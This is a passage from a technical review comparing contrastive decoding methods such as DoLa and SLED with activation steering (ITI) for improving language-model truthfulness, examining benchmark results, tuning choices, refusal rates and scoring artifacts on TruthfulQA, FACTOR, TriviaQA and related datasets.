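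SLED combines evidence from all the earlier layers, so it has no range of layers to choose, and it raised accuracy in all 14 models. Its two other settings, the size of the adjustment (the step size) and the number of top tokens it adjusts, were chosen on about 5% of the data. A rough guess might be enough, since on a sample of FACTOR, Llama-2-7B scored between 61.5% and 68% at every step size up to 2, compared with 52% for ordinary decoding. At a step size of 10, however, it scored between 41.5% and 53%. *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* compared its method with SLED after searching again for the best values for each model, using GSM8K.

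### DoLa's gains with a tuned range

These are the scores Chuang and colleagues report for ordinary decoding and for DoLa with the early range:

| Model | FACTOR news | FACTOR Wikipedia | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 58.3 → 62.0 | 58.6 → 62.2 | 60.1 → 64.1 | 10.8 → 10.5 |
| LLaMA-13B | 61.1 → 62.5 | 62.6 → 66.2 | 66.6 → 67.6 | 16.7 → 18.0 |
| LLaMA-33B | 63.8 → 65.4 | 69.5 → 70.3 | 69.9 → 72.1 | 33.8 → 35.5 |
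| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 → 66.2 | 72.2 → 72.4 | 70.5 → 72.9 | 51.2 → 54.0 |

The paper describes the FACTOR gains as 2 to 4%, but four of the eight gains are smaller than 2 points. The effect on GSM8K improves with model size, from a slight loss at 7B to a gain of 2.8 points at 65B.

The StrategyQA column shows transfer, because the range was chosen using labelled maths problems and accuracy still rose by 1 to 4 points in every model. The FACTOR results also involve some transfer, since the range for the Wikipedia passages was chosen on the news passages and vice versa. A range chosen on one dataset can therefore work on another, at least when both call for long answers.

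The StrategyQA gains also depend on another setting, the repetition penalty. Chuang and colleagues found that the penalty helped DoLa and hurt ordinary decoding. Zhang, Juan and colleagues found that DoLa without the penalty lowered StrategyQA accuracy in five of six Llama-2 models, though they also let DoLa choose from all the earlier layers.

### Fixed layers and random layers

A simpler version of DoLa contrasts the last layer with the same early layer at every token. Chuang and colleagues tried each layer of LLaMA-7B on two random samples, each a tenth of GSM8K's training problems. Layer 10 did best on one sample, even beating ordinary DoLa, but it lowered accuracy on the other, where layer 2 did best. They conclude that the best fixed layer depends on the data. However, both samples came from the same dataset, and LLaMA-7B solves only about a tenth of the problems. With about 750 problems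 in each sample, a difference of one or two percentage points between layers could be chance.

With enough labels from the dataset itself, a fixed layer often does better than the divergence rule. On TruthfulQA, layer 30 gave LLaMA-7B an MC3 of 40.0%, versus 32.1% for DoLa, and fixed layers were also slightly ahead on most of the FACTOR tests. On StrategyQA, where the fixed layer was chosen using GSM8K, DoLa was ahead by 0.2 to 1.9 points in all four models. The divergence rule thus seems most useful when the labels come from another dataset. It also reduces tuning from 16 to 40 validation runs, one per candidate layer, to just two to four.

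Picking layers at random on FACTOR hurt LLaMA-13B most, lowering its score from 61.1% to 53.8% on the news passages and from 62.6% to 54.8% on the Wikipedia passages. LLaMA-65B lost 1.5 and 5.0 points, while LLaMA-7B gained 1.7 and 1.0. Chuang and colleagues take this as evidence for the divergence rule. But if the random layers came from the whole network, many would have been late layers, which do badly on FACTOR anyway, and the losses would reflect the range of layers used more than the lack of the rule.

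### Two-model contrast on factual recall

Much of the evidence on label-free decoders is limited to TruthfulQA and FACTOR. Sakai and colleagues, for instance, leave testing on written answers to future work. Results from the few tests on recall datasets are less encouraging.

O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, contrasted LLaMA-65B with a model of 1.5 billion parameters. They added a contrast strength β, so that the new probability of a token that passes the plausibility threshold is

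$$p(x) \;\propto\; p_{\text{large}}(x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{large}}(x)}{p_{\text{small}}(x)}\right)^{\beta}$$

At β = 0 there is no contrast, and as β grows the output comes to depend only on the ratio, as in the original method. Unlike the original, this version keeps some of the large model's own preference. In the earlier example with Seattle and Olympia, β = 0.5 would give Olympia 0.70 instead of 0.90.

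With β = 0.5, contrastive decoding raised accuracy on GSM8K from 51.0% to 56.8%. When O'Brien and Lewis used the same settings on two tests of factual recall, accuracy fell from 72.2% to 69.9% on TriviaQA and from 60.0% to 57.8% on OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice test. To check whether exact-match scoring had caused the drop on TriviaQA, they read 100 answers marked wrong from each method. About half were correct (49 with ordinary decoding, 46 with contrastive decoding), which puts the true scores nearer 85.8% and 83.7%. Because the samples were small, each estimate could be off by almost 3 points, but they give no evidence that contrastive decoding helped.

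One possible reason for the loss is that the small model also assigns high probability to the right answer for many popular facts. The ratio for a right answer is then close to 1, and a wrong answer with low probability under the small model can score higher. O'Brien and Lewis didn't test this explanation.

They also didn't retune β for recall. Since β = 0 is ordinary decoding, a search that included it could have avoided the loss, but the search would have needed labelled trivia questions. The best β varies between tasks. LLaMA-65B did best at β = 1 on HellaSwag, where a model picks the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene, but on GSM8K β = 1 cut its accuracy to 44.6%, well below ordinary decoding. The size of the small model matters too, since using one with 7 billion parameters hurt performance on GSM8K.

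### Layer contrast on Natural Questions and TriviaQA

He, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *DeLTa*, ran DoLa with both halves of the network on three base models and scored written answers by exact match. They also tested the plausibility threshold without contrast.

| Model | Dataset | Unmodified | Threshold only | DoLa, early half | DoLa, late half | DeLTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | TriviaQA | 39.1 | 44.1 | 41.9 | 33.6 | 44.1 |
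| | Natural Questions | 11.5 | 13.0 | 12.8 | 10.2 | 13.0 |
| Mistral-7B | TriviaQA | 51.3 | 54.5 | 53.2 | 53.3 | 54.1 |
| | Natural Questions | 16.0 | 18.2 | 17.2 | 17.0 | 17.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TriviaQA | 50.0 | 53.8 | 53.2 | 53.1 | 53.8 |
| | Natural Questions | 14.0 | 16.4 | 15.6 | 15.3 | 16.4 |

DoLa beats the unmodified model in ten of twelve cases, but the threshold alone beats DoLa in all twelve. The program in these tests drew each token at random according to its probability, instead of always taking the most probable one, so the unmodified model sometimes wrote an unlikely token. The threshold removes those tokens, and greedy decoding would never have chosen them. Compared with the threshold alone, adding DoLa's contrast cost between 0.2 and 10.5 points. (The unmodified model also ran without the repetition penalty that all the other methods had, which makes its scores harder to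 compare.)

These results contradict the advice to use late layers for short answers. On Qwen2.5-7B, the late half scored 8.3 points lower than the early half on TriviaQA, and the other two models did about equally well with either half.

DeLTa, the new method in the paper, fits a straight line to each token's score (before the softmax) over the last few layers. It then reads the line at layer *L*, which may lie half a layer beyond the end of the network:

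$$\hat{s}^{(L)} = a + bL$$

For each dataset, He and colleagues chose *L* and the line's starting layer by accuracy on a labelled validation set. They report gains of up to 5.0 points on TriviaQA and 2.4 on Natural Questions. For Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on these two datasets, however, this search selected a line fitted to only the last two layers and evaluated at the last one. Such a line passes through both points, so it returns the model's original score, and DeLTa reduces to the threshold alone. This explains why the two columns agree for both models, and the largest reported gains come from these cases. With Mistral-7B, where the line covers more layers, DeLTa scored slightly lower than the threshold alone.

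### How many models does DoLa help?

Da Silva and colleagues tested DoLa on ten base models from seven families. For each model, they used the test questions to choose the best of four ranges and then the best of six thresholds. This favours DoLa, because the chosen settings were not tested on unseen questions. They kept the final softmax for the TruthfulQA scores.

| Model | TruthfulQA MC1 | FACTOR news |
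|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 26 → 32 | 58 → 63 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 23 → 26 | 51 → 48 |
| Llama-2-7B | 29 → 29 | 72 → 73 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 → 32 | 76 → 76 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 → 32 | 76 → 76 |
| OLMo-7B | 25 → 25 | 67 → 67 |
| Llama-3-70B | 35 → 35 | 85 → 86 |
| Qwen2-7B | 39 → 37 | 69 → 68 |
| Llama-2-70B | 37 → 34 | 83 → 82 |
| Qwen2-72B | 44 → 39 | 82 → 82 |

Of the ten models Da Silva and colleagues tested, DoLa clearly helped two on TruthfulQA and one on FACTOR. Only LLaMA-7B, which Chuang and colleagues had used to develop the method, gained on both. Da Silva and colleagues' detailed results differ by a few points for some models, and in one place they show a small gain for Qwen2-7B. Chuang and colleagues report that DoLa also helped MPT-7B, which was not among the ten. Its True\*Info rose from 26.6% to 46.0%, and its FACTOR scores rose by 1.1 and 3.3 points.

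Even the two successes on TruthfulQA required removing the threshold (τ = 0). At the usual τ of 0.1, LLaMA-7B's MC1 was 25.5%, no better than with ordinary decoding. (Chuang and colleagues got 31.9% with the same settings, so the two implementations probably differ.) On FACTOR, removing the threshold cut LLaMA-7B's gain from 4.1 points to 0.3 and lowered Pythia's accuracy to 28.3%, not much better than guessing. The best threshold, like the best range, therefore depends on the dataset.

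Da Silva and colleagues also showed that the original multiple-choice gains can appear without any contrast. They took the last layer's raw token scores, made them all positive, added 20 to each and summed them over the answer without a softmax. The constant alone gives a 12-token answer 80 more points than an 8-token one, so longer answers tend to score highest, and in TruthfulQA the longest answer is sometimes the right one. This method raised LLaMA-7B's MC1 from 25.7% to 31.8%, compared with 31.6% for DoLa without the softmax. It gave a higher MC1 than that version of DoLa in all ten models.

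It is unclear why so few models benefit from DoLa. None of the architectural differences examined, such as layer count or vocabulary size, matched the pattern. One suspected cause was a second stage of pre-training, common in newer models, which might make answers emerge abruptly in late layers. But OLMo checkpoints from the end of each stage looked alike, and the abrupt rise was already there after 100 billion tokens of training. So there is no known way to predict from a model's design whether DoLa will help it.

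### The sense in which these methods are label-free

A decoder such as DoLa is label-free in that it calculates a token's score without using answers marked true or false. Labels are used only in the validation run, to select one of a few layer ranges for that calculation. There are two ranges to choose from for LLaMA-7B and four for LLaMA-65B. ITI uses labels to compute 48 directions of 128 numbers each for LLaMA-7B.

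The choice between two layer ranges can still decide whether accuracy rises or falls, as it does for LLaMA-7B on FACTOR. A user without labels can borrow the range from a similar dataset, which worked for StrategyQA. Deciding whether to use contrastive decoding at all is harder. Ordinary decoding was as good or better for most of the models in these tests, and checking this for a new model requires questions with known answers.

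## Which method gains more when both are run on the same models and datasets?

Most results so far come from papers that tested only one family of methods. Their scores are hard to compare because even the scores for the unmodified models differ between papers. For LLaMA-7B, True\*Info on TruthfulQA without any intervention ranges from 21.2% in *Probe-Free Low-Rank Activation Intervention* (2025) to 30.5% in Li and colleagues' paper. That is a difference of 9.3 points, while ITI gained 11.8 points in its original test. Determining which method helps more requires running both on the same model, with the same prompt and judge.

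### A near tie on LLaMA-7B

Chuang and colleagues compared DoLa with ITI on LLaMA-7B. True\*Info was 26.9% with ordinary decoding, 43.5% with ITI and 40.8% with DoLa. MC1 was 25.6% with ordinary decoding, 25.9% with ITI and 32.2% with DoLa. They conclude that DoLa matches ITI on written answers without supervised training.

The two methods probably did not run under the same conditions, though. Li and colleagues report the same 43.5% for ITI with labels from 5% of the questions, but their unmodified model scored 30.5%, not 26.9%. Chuang and colleagues also leave ITI's informativeness and refusal rate blank, which suggests they copied the other figures from the earlier paper. ITI gained 13.0 points over the baseline in its own tests, and DoLa gained 13.9 over the baseline in its tests. With 817 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so neither method has a clear lead.

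ITI and DoLa differed more in their answers than in their totals. ITI gave 49.1% true answers and DoLa 42.1%, but nearly all of DoLa's true answers were also informative, while at least a tenth of ITI's true answers were not.

DoLa's lead on MC1 means less than it seems. Da Silva and colleagues got almost the same MC1 as DoLa on LLaMA-7B by adding a constant to each token's score, without using contrast. On the three larger LLaMA models, DoLa changed MC1 by only +0.6, −1.2 and +0.3 points.

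### Refusals and the ranking of the methods

Chuang and colleagues also tested the two-model form of contrastive decoding on the larger models, with LLaMA-7B as the weaker model. The last column below is the average for true answers multiplied by the average for informative ones, a figure that is not in their paper.

| Model | Method | True | Informative | "I have no comment" | True\*Info as reported | Product of averages |
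|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | Ordinary | 30.4 | 96.3 | 2.9 | 26.9 | 29.3 |
| | DoLa | 42.1 | 98.3 | 0.6 | 40.8 | 41.4 |
| LLaMA-13B | Ordinary | 38.8 | 93.6 | 6.7 | 32.4 | 36.3 |
| | Two models | 55.3 | 80.2 | 20.3 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| | DoLa | 48.8 | 94.9 | 2.1 | 44.6 | 46.3 |
| LLaMA-33B | Ordinary | 62.5 | 69.0 | 38.1 | 31.7 | 43.1 |
| | Two models | 81.5 | 45.0 | 62.7 | 36.7 | 36.7 |
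| | DoLa | 56.4 | 92.4 | 8.2 | 49.1 | 52.1 |
| LLaMA-65B | Ordinary | 50.2 | 84.5 | 19.1 | 34.8 | 42.4 |
| | Two models | 75.0 | 57.9 | 44.6 | 43.4 | 43.4 |
| | DoLa | 54.3 | 94.7 | 4.8 | 49.2 | 51.4 |

Contrasting two models gave the highest share of true answers at every model size tested. With LLaMA-65B, however, true answers rose by 24.8 points and refusals by 25.5, so the new refusals could account for the whole gain. The suspected cause is that the larger model follows the prompt better, and the prompt suggests the reply "I have no comment". Suppose LLaMA-65B gives the start of that reply a probability of 0.2 and LLaMA-7B gives it 0.02, while the start of a popular myth gets 0.5 and 0.4. The ratios are 10 and 1.25, so contrasting the models picks the refusal.

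DoLa had the opposite effect. With LLaMA-33B, it cut refusals from 38.1% to 8.2%, and the share of true answers fell by 6 points. When asked about the effects of red shoes, the unmodified model replied that it had no comment, while the model with DoLa replied that red shoes make it more difficult to hide, which the judge marked false. This may be because the refusal is a phrase from the prompt. Chuang and colleagues observed that predictions of words copied from the question change little after the middle layers. If the same is true of this phrase, contrasting the final layer with another late layer gives it a probability ratio close to 1, and other replies can score higher.

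The reported True\*Info scores also make two-model contrast look better than it was. Its three scores equal average truthfulness multiplied by average informativeness. The scores for ordinary decoding and DoLa are lower than that calculation would give, and seem to have been multiplied answer by answer and then averaged. When every method is scored the same way, two-model contrast gained 8 points at 13B, lost 6 at 33B and gained 1 at 65B, whereas the paper's scores show gains of 12, 5 and 9. DoLa gained between 9 and 12 points at every size. If ITI's 43.5% is also a product of averages, the matching figure for DoLa is 41.4%, so the two are about level.

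Using LLaMA-7B as the weaker model follows the advice of Li, Holtzman and colleagues, since it is the smallest LLaMA model, but an even weaker model might have worked better. On GSM8K, Chuang and colleagues also tried smaller models from other developers, and the smallest, with 1.3 billion parameters, gave better results than LLaMA-7B. Even with that model, only LLaMA-33B did better than with ordinary decoding. On FACTOR, where no model can refuse, the two forms of contrast had closer scores. DoLa scored 0.2 to 2.1 points higher in five of six comparisons and 1.0 point lower in the sixth, on the Wikipedia passages with LLaMA-33B.

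### How much of the MC2 gain is a change of scale?

Half of DoLa's 23-point gain in MC2 with LLaMA-7B came from leaving out the final softmax. With the larger models, MC2 rose by 13 to 22 points while MC1 hardly changed.

To see how this can happen, let $s_i$ be the score of listed answer *i*, normally its log-probability, and multiply all the scores by a constant *c*:

$$\mathrm{MC2} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{true}} e^{c\,s_i}}{\sum_{i} e^{c\,s_i}}$$

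The earlier example with squared probabilities corresponds to *c* = 2, and MC1 and MC3 are the same for any positive *c*. When *c* is close to 0, every answer counts about equally, and MC2 is close to the share of true answers in the list. On TruthfulQA that share is roughly 44%, higher than the 40.6% LLaMA-7B scored with its own probabilities. When *c* is large, the most probable answer gets nearly all the weight, and MC2 approaches the share of questions on which a true answer ranks first.

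How the paper scores discarded tokens also pushes MC2 towards these extremes. In the multiple-choice tests, a token below the plausibility threshold scores −1000 instead of minus infinity, so an answer with one such token has practically no weight compared with an answer that has none.

Chen and colleagues ranked TruthfulQA's answers on the base model Llama-2-7B by an entropy score alone (described below), without using the probabilities. MC1 fell from 28.5% to 27.1%, but MC2 rose from 43.4% to 61.1%, almost as large a gain as DoLa's on LLaMA-7B. A method can therefore raise MC2 substantially while picking the best answer less often.

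Other tests of DoLa differ even on whether it raises or lowers scores. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, Chen and colleagues found an MC2 of 50.5% with DoLa and 50.6% without it. On the same model, Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?* that DoLa raised MC2 from 54.6% to 60.8% but lowered MC1 from 37.6% to 32.9%. In *Temporal Guidance for Large Language Models* (2026), DoLa raised a newer model's MC1 from 18.2% to 54.5% and lowered its MC2 from 74.3% to 42.1%. The paper also reports an MC1 of 88.0% and an MC2 of 17.4% for another model with DoLa. That MC2 is about the lowest possible with such a high MC1, which points to a problem with the scoring.

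Scale can't explain all of the gain, however. MC3 depends only on the order of the answers, and for LLaMA-7B it rose from 19.2% to 28.2% even with the final softmax in place. So the contrast moved some true answers above the false ones, though the length effect that Da Silva and colleagues found may explain part of this.

### Written answers on three recall datasets

Chen and colleagues ran ITI and DoLa on three Llama 2 chat models and scored written answers to three recall datasets (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and HotpotQA) and to TruthfulQA. This is a harder test than the two-choice ranking Li and colleagues used for ITI's transfer. The table also includes Chen and colleagues' own method, Activation Decoding, and shows exact match for the recall datasets.

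| Model | Method | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | TruthfulQA, True\*Info | TruthfulQA, true | TruthfulQA, "I have no comment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Ordinary | 44.4 | 21.8 | 19.6 | 55.8 | 62.9 | 12.7 |
| | ITI | 46.5 | 23.5 | 19.7 | 52.5 | 66.5 | 21.6 |
| | DoLa | 45.2 | 22.7 | 20.4 | 58.5 | 61.1 | 7.2 |
| | Activation Decoding | 46.4 | 23.0 | 22.5 | 59.1 | 63.2 | 9.7 |
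| 13B | Ordinary | 63.0 | 33.1 | 23.8 | 57.5 | 66.5 | 13.6 |
| | ITI | 63.0 | 33.1 | 23.8 | 57.8 | 66.6 | 13.5 |
| | DoLa | 63.2 | 34.6 | 24.5 | 60.0 | 68.1 | 13.0 |
| | Activation Decoding | 64.5 | 35.9 | 25.6 | 62.3 | 64.3 | 5.5 |
| 70B | Ordinary | 73.3 | 40.7 | 30.2 | 47.1 | 68.8 | 30.0 |
| | ITI | 73.4 | 40.7 | 30.2 | 47.1 | 68.8 | 30.0 |
| | DoLa | 74.1 | 41.9 | 31.2 | 54.3 | 71.8 | 23.0 |
| | Activation Decoding | 74.2 | 42.4 | 31.6 | 55.7 | 65.7 | 15.7 |

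These figures are from the version published at ICML, a machine-learning conference. The preprint by Chen and colleagues has the same figures for ordinary decoding, ITI and DoLa, but its figure for Activation Decoding on HotpotQA with the 7B model is 21.0% instead of 22.5%.

At 7B parameters, ITI gained more than DoLa on TriviaQA (2.1 points against 0.8) and Natural Questions (1.7 against 0.9), while DoLa gained more on HotpotQA (0.8 against 0.1). On TruthfulQA, the source of ITI's labels, ITI lowered True\*Info by 3.3 points and DoLa raised it by 2.7.

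The TruthfulQA result again depends on refusals. ITI lowered the 7B model's rate of false answers from 37.1% to 33.5%, but made it decline to answer far more often. DoLa raised the rate slightly, to 38.9%, and made the model decline less often. Someone who minds false answers more than non-answers would prefer ITI here, despite its lower score. At 70B the comparison favors DoLa more, since it increased both truthfulness and informativeness.

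The recall scores reported as exact match must use a looser criterion. Chen and colleagues probably counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference anywhere. An answer identical to the reference has an F1 of 1, so the average F1 can't be lower than strict exact match. Yet on Natural Questions the unmodified 70B model has a reported exact match of 40.7% and an F1 of 34.1%. The looser criterion would accept long replies, but F1 falls when a reply has extra words. With DoLa, the 70B model's F1 on TriviaQA rose by 3.9 points while its reported exact match rose by 0.8, so DoLa probably shortened replies more often than it corrected them.

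### How far to trust the one-point gaps

Chen and colleagues chose the settings for every method by two-fold validation on each dataset. ITI's directions came from TruthfulQA, but the TriviaQA settings for both ITI and DoLa came from TriviaQA questions with known answers. The test therefore measures how well the methods perform with some labels from the target dataset.

They also present a version that uses TruthfulQA to choose the settings for every method. The rows for ITI and DoLa are identical to the earlier ones, except that DoLa's score for the 7B model on Natural Questions is 22.8% instead of 22.7%. Perhaps the same settings were best in every case. But the stated criterion was True\*Info, and by that criterion ITI at 7B was worse than no steering. The repeated rows are therefore weak evidence that either method works with settings chosen on another dataset.

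Only the 7B rows compare two working methods, so the results for the larger models provide little evidence about ITI. At 13B, ITI changed neither exact match nor F1 on any of the three recall datasets, and at 70B all seven TruthfulQA scores are the same as with ordinary decoding. A shift of meaningful size would have changed some answers, so either validation picked a very small intervention strength or the code did not apply the shift properly. Steering can affect the 13B model. In *Probe-Free Low-Rank Activation Intervention*, a different steering method raised its True\*Info from 51.9% to 60.7%, and ITI itself changed several of its scores in the tests by Bi and colleagues.

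Those rows involve gaps of about one point. When two methods answer the same *n* questions, and a share *d* of the questions are ones that only one of them gets right, the standard error of the gap is approximately

$$\mathrm{SE} \approx \sqrt{d/n}$$

If *d* is 10%, the standard error on all 3,610 questions of the closed-book Natural Questions test would be 0.5 points, and a one-point gap would be borderline significant. On the 722 questions that Chen and colleagues used to time the methods, the same gap would be smaller than the standard error, which would be 1.2 points. ITI leads DoLa by 0.8 points on Natural Questions.

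DoLa's small advantage over ordinary decoding is harder to dismiss, because it appears in all nine combinations of model and recall dataset and averages 0.9 points. DoLa also gained 0.5 to 1.1 points on the same datasets with Mistral-7B. The baseline here was greedy decoding, which already picks the most probable token, so the plausibility threshold alone can't explain these gains, though it might explain those in the tests by He and colleagues.

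However, the 7B model took 222 seconds to answer the 722 questions with DoLa and 168 without it, a larger slowdown than in the other measurements. ITI would have added almost no time with its shift stored in the bias.

### Activation Decoding

Chen and colleagues based Activation Decoding on the observation that when a model is about to give a correct answer, a few words of the prompt tend to be strongly linked to that answer, while support for a wrong answer is spread more evenly. For example, when asked which sense the condition hyposmia affects, the model answered "Hearing" under greedy decoding. Activation Decoding picked "Smell", which was strongly linked to the word "Hyposmia".

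For a candidate token *v*, the method takes the activation at each prompt position *i* in one late layer and applies the output map, which gives a probability *s(i, v)*. It normalises these values over the positions, computes their entropy and lowers the token's probability if the entropy is high:

$$\tilde{P}(i \mid v) = \frac{e^{s(i,v)}}{\sum_m e^{s(m,v)}}, \qquad E(v) = -\sum_i \tilde{P}(i \mid v)\log \tilde{P}(i \mid v), \qquad p'(v) \propto p(v)\,e^{-\lambda E(v)}$$

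The prompt doesn't change while the model writes, so the program can compute all the entropies once, in advance. Like DoLa, the method needs labels only to choose its settings, here the layer and λ.

In the printed formula, *s* lies between 0 and 1, so no position can have more than *e* times the weight of another, and the entropies of two tokens can differ by at most 0.12. At λ = 0.5, the value used for the 7B model, this would change the odds between two tokens by at most 6%, too little to affect many answers. The paper's pseudocode skips the normalisation and allows larger changes, so the experiments may have used that version.

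Chen and colleagues also measured how well several scores separate correct answers from incorrect ones on CounterFact, a set of short factual prompts. They used AUROC, the probability that a random correct answer scores higher than a random incorrect one. When the incorrect answers came from the dataset, ordinary likelihood reached 70.8%, DoLa's contrasted score 69.0%, and likelihood with the entropy term 72.7%. When the incorrect answers were the model's own errors, the figures were 72.1%, 72.3%, and 74.2%. At least on this model and these prompts, DoLa's contrast added almost no information about which answers were right.

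Activation Decoding had the highest True\*Info at all three model sizes and beat DoLa on every recall dataset when its settings were tuned for each dataset. When the settings were chosen on TruthfulQA instead, its gains at 7B shrank from 2.0 to 0.6 points on TriviaQA, from 2.9 to 0.6 on HotpotQA and from 1.2 to 0.3 on Natural Questions. It kept most of its gains at 13B and 70B. A label-free method can therefore lose most of its benefit when its settings come from another dataset, though it doesn't always.

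### Later comparisons

Newer papers more often compare methods within a single family. *LayerCake* (2025) tests its decoder on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA against greedy decoding, DoLa and SLED, but not against steering. He et al. also include no steering method. *Probe-Free Low-Rank Activation Intervention* compares its method with ITI and with labelled examples in the prompt, but not with contrastive decoding.

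One exception is *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), which found no gain from either family on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Greedy decoding gave answers that were both true and informative to 59 of 100 TruthfulQA questions, compared with 58 for DoLa, 57 for two-model contrast and 56 for ITI.

*Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) applies DoLa and ITI to a LLaMA model and to the newer Qwen3.5-9B. DoLa needed no preparation but required custom decoding code. ITI required collecting activations first, which took about 0.03 seconds per prompt on LLaMA and 0.7 seconds on Qwen, whose recurrent layers ran slowly without specialised software. At those speeds, collecting activations for the 5,918 question-answer pairs from TruthfulQA would take about three minutes on LLaMA and more than an hour on Qwen.

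### When the prompt contradicts what the model has stored

Both kinds of method try to bring out what a model learned in training, which could do harm when the prompt contains newer or better information, such as documents from a search system. Bi and colleagues tested this with Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-2-13B-Chat on MQuAKE.

Each prompt states an altered fact that the model has to use in a chain of reasoning. One prompt states that Stan Lee created the wrestling show *WWE Velocity* and that the official language of the United States is German. The model is asked for the official language of the country where the spouse of the show's creator is a citizen, and the expected answer is "German". Each prompt also contains 3 to 10 worked examples of such questions.

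The table gives accuracy on this task next to two measures of factuality from the same paper. FActScore breaks a long answer into single facts and measures the share that are correct. ICD (induce-then-contrast decoding) subtracts the predictions of a copy of the model fine-tuned to give false answers, so it is a contrastive method that does use labelled falsehoods.

| Model | Method | MC1 | FActScore | Altered facts, 3 examples | Altered facts, 10 examples | Altered facts, 10 examples with written reasoning |
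|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Ordinary | 37.6 | 63.8 | 68.5 | 81.3 | 82.5 |
| | DoLa | 32.9 | 61.3 | 52.3 | 66.5 | 62.5 |
| | ICD | 46.3 | 66.3 | 50.1 | 64.9 | 60.5 |
| | ITI | 37.0 | 62.4 | 51.9 | 67.5 | 65.7 |
| | TruthX | 54.2 | 65.3 | 26.7 | 32.7 | 26.5 |
| 13B | Ordinary | 37.7 | 52.5 | 78.3 | 86.1 | 86.3 |
| | DoLa | 37.3 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 70.2 | 70.3 |
| | Two models | 28.2 | 53.5 | 55.2 | 67.1 | 64.9 |
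| | ICD | 45.6 | 59.5 | 59.5 | 72.4 | 67.6 |
| | ITI | 38.9 | 55.3 | 64.3 | 74.2 | 65.7 |

Every method made the models much less likely to use the altered facts. DoLa and ITI had about the same effect at 7B, and TruthX, which had the highest MC1, had by far the largest. Bi and colleagues also used MeLLo, which splits a question into steps and checks each one against the supplied facts, but accuracy still fell. At 7B, it fell from 54.5% to 39.4% with DoLa, 31.5% with ITI and 22.6% with TruthX. At 13B, it fell from 63.8% to 35.6% with DoLa, 38.6% with two-model contrast and 34.5% with ITI.

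DoLa and ITI gained little. At 7B, both lowered MC1 and FActScore. At 13B, DoLa raised FActScore by 7.3 points, but the share of prompts the model responded to fell from 77.0% to 55.8%. The higher score may only reflect the model skipping harder prompts. ITI raised FActScore by 2.8 points at 13B, with a slightly higher response rate.

For DoLa, the loss would follow from the way it picks tokens. Suppose the prompt names Spokane as the capital of Washington State. The last layer gives Spokane 0.60 and Olympia 0.20, while an earlier layer, which has already copied the name from the prompt, gives them 0.40 and 0.02. Olympia's ratio is 10 and Spokane's is 1.5, so DoLa answers "Olympia". (The numbers are invented, and Bi and colleagues did not test this explanation.)

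Their measurements do show a shift towards stored facts. In the unmodified 7B model, tokens for the supplied fact were on average 33.6 points more probable than tokens for the stored one. DoLa, ICD and ITI reduced that gap to between 7.7 and 23.9 points, and TruthX reversed it, making tokens for the stored fact 7.6 points more probable. Activations for the supplied facts also stayed closer to their earlier positions under ITI and TruthX than in the unmodified model.

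Some of the lost accuracy may come from how Bi and colleagues scored and sampled answers. They also counted an answer as unfaithful if it ignored the format of the worked examples, and they sampled answers at random instead of using greedy decoding. Methods from outside the two families did just as badly. With 3 examples, the 7B model scored 48.8% when it first had to recite relevant passages from memory, and between 40.6% and 50.2% after three kinds of fine-tuning for honesty or factuality. The study did not include a control with a random shift of similar size, which would show how much of the loss any disturbance causes.

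The supplied facts were also deliberately false. A model fails this test if it insists that the official language of the United States is not German, even though it is right. Bi and colleagues use the altered facts as a stand-in for updates that a model has not learned, and a correct update would conflict with its stored knowledge in the same way. But most correct passages agree with what the model has stored or fill a gap in it, and the experiment doesn't show how either method performs on those.

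## Do true and false answers look the same inside the model across datasets?

A direction learned on TruthfulQA can help on TriviaQA only if the activations of true and false answers differ in roughly the same way on both. Researchers can check this without steering the model, by training a probe on one dataset and testing whether it separates true from false answers on another. The result doesn't depend on choosing a good intervention strength, although a probe will still fail on facts the model never learned.

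### Simple statements and their negations

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) began with statements so simple that the models have almost certainly learned whether they are true, such as "The city of Baghdad is in China". Each dataset follows one template, about cities, Spanish vocabulary or the larger of two numbers. Further datasets negate these statements or join two of them. They trained probes on one or two datasets at a time, using activations from LLaMA-2 base models at the end of each statement, and tested them on all the other datasets, including about 38,000 claims from earlier work that were more varied.

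In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained only on "larger than" and "smaller than" statements about numbers correctly classified over 95% of the statements about Spanish translations. These topics have so little in common that the probes must have learned something fairly general. Probes generalised less well in the 7B model, where the number statements grouped by surface features such as the word "eighty".

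The general feature might only be how probable a statement sounds, but negation helps rule this out. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most probable country is France, which makes the statement false. Truth correlates with log-probability at 0.95 for affirmative Spanish statements and −0.89 for negated ones. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on text without factual claims, labelled by whether the last token was likely. These probes did well on the affirmative Spanish statements but worse than chance where true statements tend to be improbable, so the truth probes must use more than likelihood.

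Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't distinguish truth from what is "commonly believed", since the two coincide for simple statements. In TruthfulQA, however, the false answers are often popular beliefs. A direction for "commonly believed" would separate true from false city statements almost perfectly but get much of TruthfulQA backwards.

Whether probes transfer to negated statements also depends on the model. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on negated versions of the same facts. The probes cleared a low bar, an AUROC above 0.5, on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B or its chat version, on four in Llama-3.1-8B and on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Most of the transfer tests for steering used Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose activations may represent truth less consistently than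 those of larger models.

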